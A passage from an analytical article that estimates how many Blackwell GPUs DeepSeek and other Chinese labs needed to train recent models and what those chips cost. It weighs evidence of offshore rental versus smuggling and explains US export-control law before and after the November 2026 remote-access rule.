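A B200 can perform at most about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. In practice chips are idle much of the time, waiting for data or for other chips, so DePue assumes 35% utilization, or about 0.79 × 10^15 operations per second. Dividing the total number of operations by this speed gives 3.2 billion GPU-seconds, or about 880,000 GPU-hours. If training V4-Flash took six to eight weeks (1,008 to 1,344 hours), as he assumes, DeepSeek would have needed **about 660 to 870 GPUs**.

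Unemployment Labs gives a best estimate of 1,000 to 1,500 and a range of 250 to 4,500. The calculation here falls inside the range but below the best estimate, which implies about 1.3 to 1.5 million GPU-hours over the same period. DePue must therefore have assumed a slower chip or more computation. The width of his range is reasonable, because modest changes in the assumptions have a large effect:

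| Chip and arithmetic | Utilization | Length of run | GPUs needed for V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200, 16-bit | 35% | 8 weeks | 660 |
| B200, 16-bit | 35% | 6 weeks | 870 |
| B200, 8-bit | 35% | 10 weeks | 260 |
| B200, 16-bit | 10% | 4 weeks | 4,600 |
| H800, 16-bit | 35% | 8 weeks | 1,500 |
| H800, 16-bit | 35% | 6 weeks | 2,000 |

The last two rows bear on training. DeepSeek disclosed that it used 2,048 H800s for V3. The same cluster could have trained V4-Flash in about six weeks, so the size of that job is no reason to think DeepSeek needed Blackwell. The case for Blackwell is stronger with V4-Pro. DePue's best estimate for that model is 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell GPUs, which do as much work as roughly 4,600 to 5,700 H800s. To finish in the same time on H800s, DeepSeek would have needed more than twice its V3 cluster, though it may have acquired more Hopper chips since then.

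DePue checked the method on V3, for which it gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips. The result can be reproduced from V3's 37 billion weights per token and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which come to 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or 2.64 million H800-hours at 35% utilization. DeepSeek's own total, which Gregory Allen cites in testimony to Congress, is 6% higher at 2,788,000 GPU-hours. That total would take 57 days on 2,048 chips.

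The estimate agrees well, but V3 is a single model, and DeepSeek had published the answer before DePue chose his utilization figure. The same utilization may not apply to Blackwell, especially if a team was using the chips for the first time. Owen notes that DePue is not confident in the GPU counts.

DePue also estimates what the clusters cost. The Wall Street Journal reported that about 36,000 Blackwell chips for ByteDance's use in Malaysia would cost more than $2.5 billion, from which DePue derives a price of roughly $70,000 per GPU. At that price, DeepSeek would have paid $70 million to $105 million for the 1,000 to 1,500 GPUs in the V4-Flash estimate. DePue puts the largest cluster at $150 million to $200 million and all five together at more than half a billion dollars.

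Renting GPUs for a single training run costs much less than buying them. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), renting a B300 cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October 2026. At that price, even 1.5 million GPU-hours for V4-Flash would cost less than $12 million, though prices may have been different when DeepSeek trained the model. DePue also estimates that the companies have probably spent billions of dollars on export-controlled GPUs, which is harder to judge without knowing whether they bought or rented their chips.

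### Where the chips were

A B300 in Malaysia produces the same starting values as a B300 in Shanghai, so the weights contain no information about where the chip was. Location has to be inferred from other evidence, which suggests different places for different companies.

A Chinese company can use Nvidia chips without importing them by renting time in a data center abroad. Its engineers send their code and data over the internet and download the finished weights. "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it," Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, said in an article from China Money Network. His example was a data center in Johor, Malaysia, that follows all the rules while a customer logs in from Shenzhen.

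Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asia on servers with H20s. The H20 is a Hopper chip, so a model trained offshore does not necessarily have a Blackwell fingerprint.

Most of the evidence about Moonshot suggests that it used Nvidia chips outside China. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said in the summer of 2026 that the company had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to China Money Network. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by the technology publication The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to the development of Kimi K3. The Business Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that Moonshot would expect the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year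 or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. A Blackwell system outside China is the most likely source of K3's starting values, although this evidence does not prove it.

The allegations about DeepSeek, by contrast, involve smuggling. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek had built its new model with thousands of chips that smugglers dismantled overseas and brought into China. In February 2026 Reuters reported a US official's claim that DeepSeek had trained a model on Blackwell chips. The same story quotes Saif Khan, a former technology director at the White House's National Security Council, on Chinese companies' "reliance on smuggled Blackwells".

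DePue's results make it more credible that DeepSeek had access to Blackwell, which is one part of these allegations. He reached that conclusion from the weights alone, while the people who made the allegations relied on evidence they did not publish. But the weights would look the same if DeepSeek had rented the chips legally in another country, so the match doesn't support the claim of smuggling.

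Trade statistics make large-scale smuggling plausible in general. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Part of the evidence is that China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records imports by where they were made and Taiwan records exports by their next destination, so only China counts a Taiwanese server shipped through Malaysia as trade between the two. The category also includes ordinary servers, but units from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which suggests that many contain AI chips.

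If the estimate is right, DeepSeek could easily have found enough chips inside China. At 2 kilowatts per GPU, including supporting equipment, a cluster of 3,000 Blackwell GPUs would need roughly 6 megawatts, which is less than half a percent of the estimated total. But national trade figures can't show which company used the chips, and they include other restricted chips as well as Blackwell.

Nvidia's position has changed. It told The Information in 2025 that it had seen no evidence of the smuggling described in the DeepSeek story, which it said "seems far-fetched". DeepSeek did not respond to the publication's request for comment. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had also said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of chips being diverted, noting that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people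 were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips, according to ChinaTechNews' *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). He was speaking about smuggling in general, and his statement doesn't identify the source of the chips behind any of the six models.

### Whether anyone broke export law

Whether a company's use of the chips was legal depends on how it got access to them. All six models came out before new US rules took effect on 19 November 2026, so the earlier rules are the relevant ones.

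| How the company used Blackwell | Legal position under the earlier rules |
|---|---|
| It rented time in a foreign-owned data center outside China | Generally legal |
| It used chips shipped to China with a US license | Legal, but there are no reports of such a license |
| It used chips shipped to China without a license | The shipment was illegal |

A Tom's Hardware article from before the change explains that renting was legal as long as a compliant third party owned and managed the hardware. The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule would have treated renting abroad as a way of evading the export ban, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company could even legally build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad.

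The table simplifies the law in two ways. A chip outside China may still have left the United States illegally, for example if the buyer lied about who would use it. And if someone did break the law, it may have been an exporter or a middleman who supplied the chips, while the AI company may only have rented them.

The US government may also take a stricter view of past rentals than most companies did at the time. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the new rule includes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier data center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access were legal. A company that thought it was renting legally could still face a dispute.

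Under the new rule, anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data center anywhere needs a license if they know the data center will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Cornelißen gives the threshold as the equivalent of about 750 H100s or 330 B200s. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. The rule also adds a license requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

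There is no good evidence that the rule was a response to DePue's report, although the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced it on 15 November, three days after he published. The announcement refers to the general problem of remote access and doesn't mention his findings. The government had also been working on the idea for months. The Tom's Hardware article *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* had reported that officials might share a draft with industry as early as September.

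DePue's best estimate for each of the five training runs is above 330 Blackwell GPUs, so under the rule, a data center that bought new chips for a run of that size would now normally need a license, even outside China. If a Chinese model started in 2027 has a Blackwell fingerprint, there will be fewer legal explanations for it. An investigator would still have to show that the company also trained the model on Blackwell, because a single rented server is enough to leave the fingerprint and is far below the threshold.
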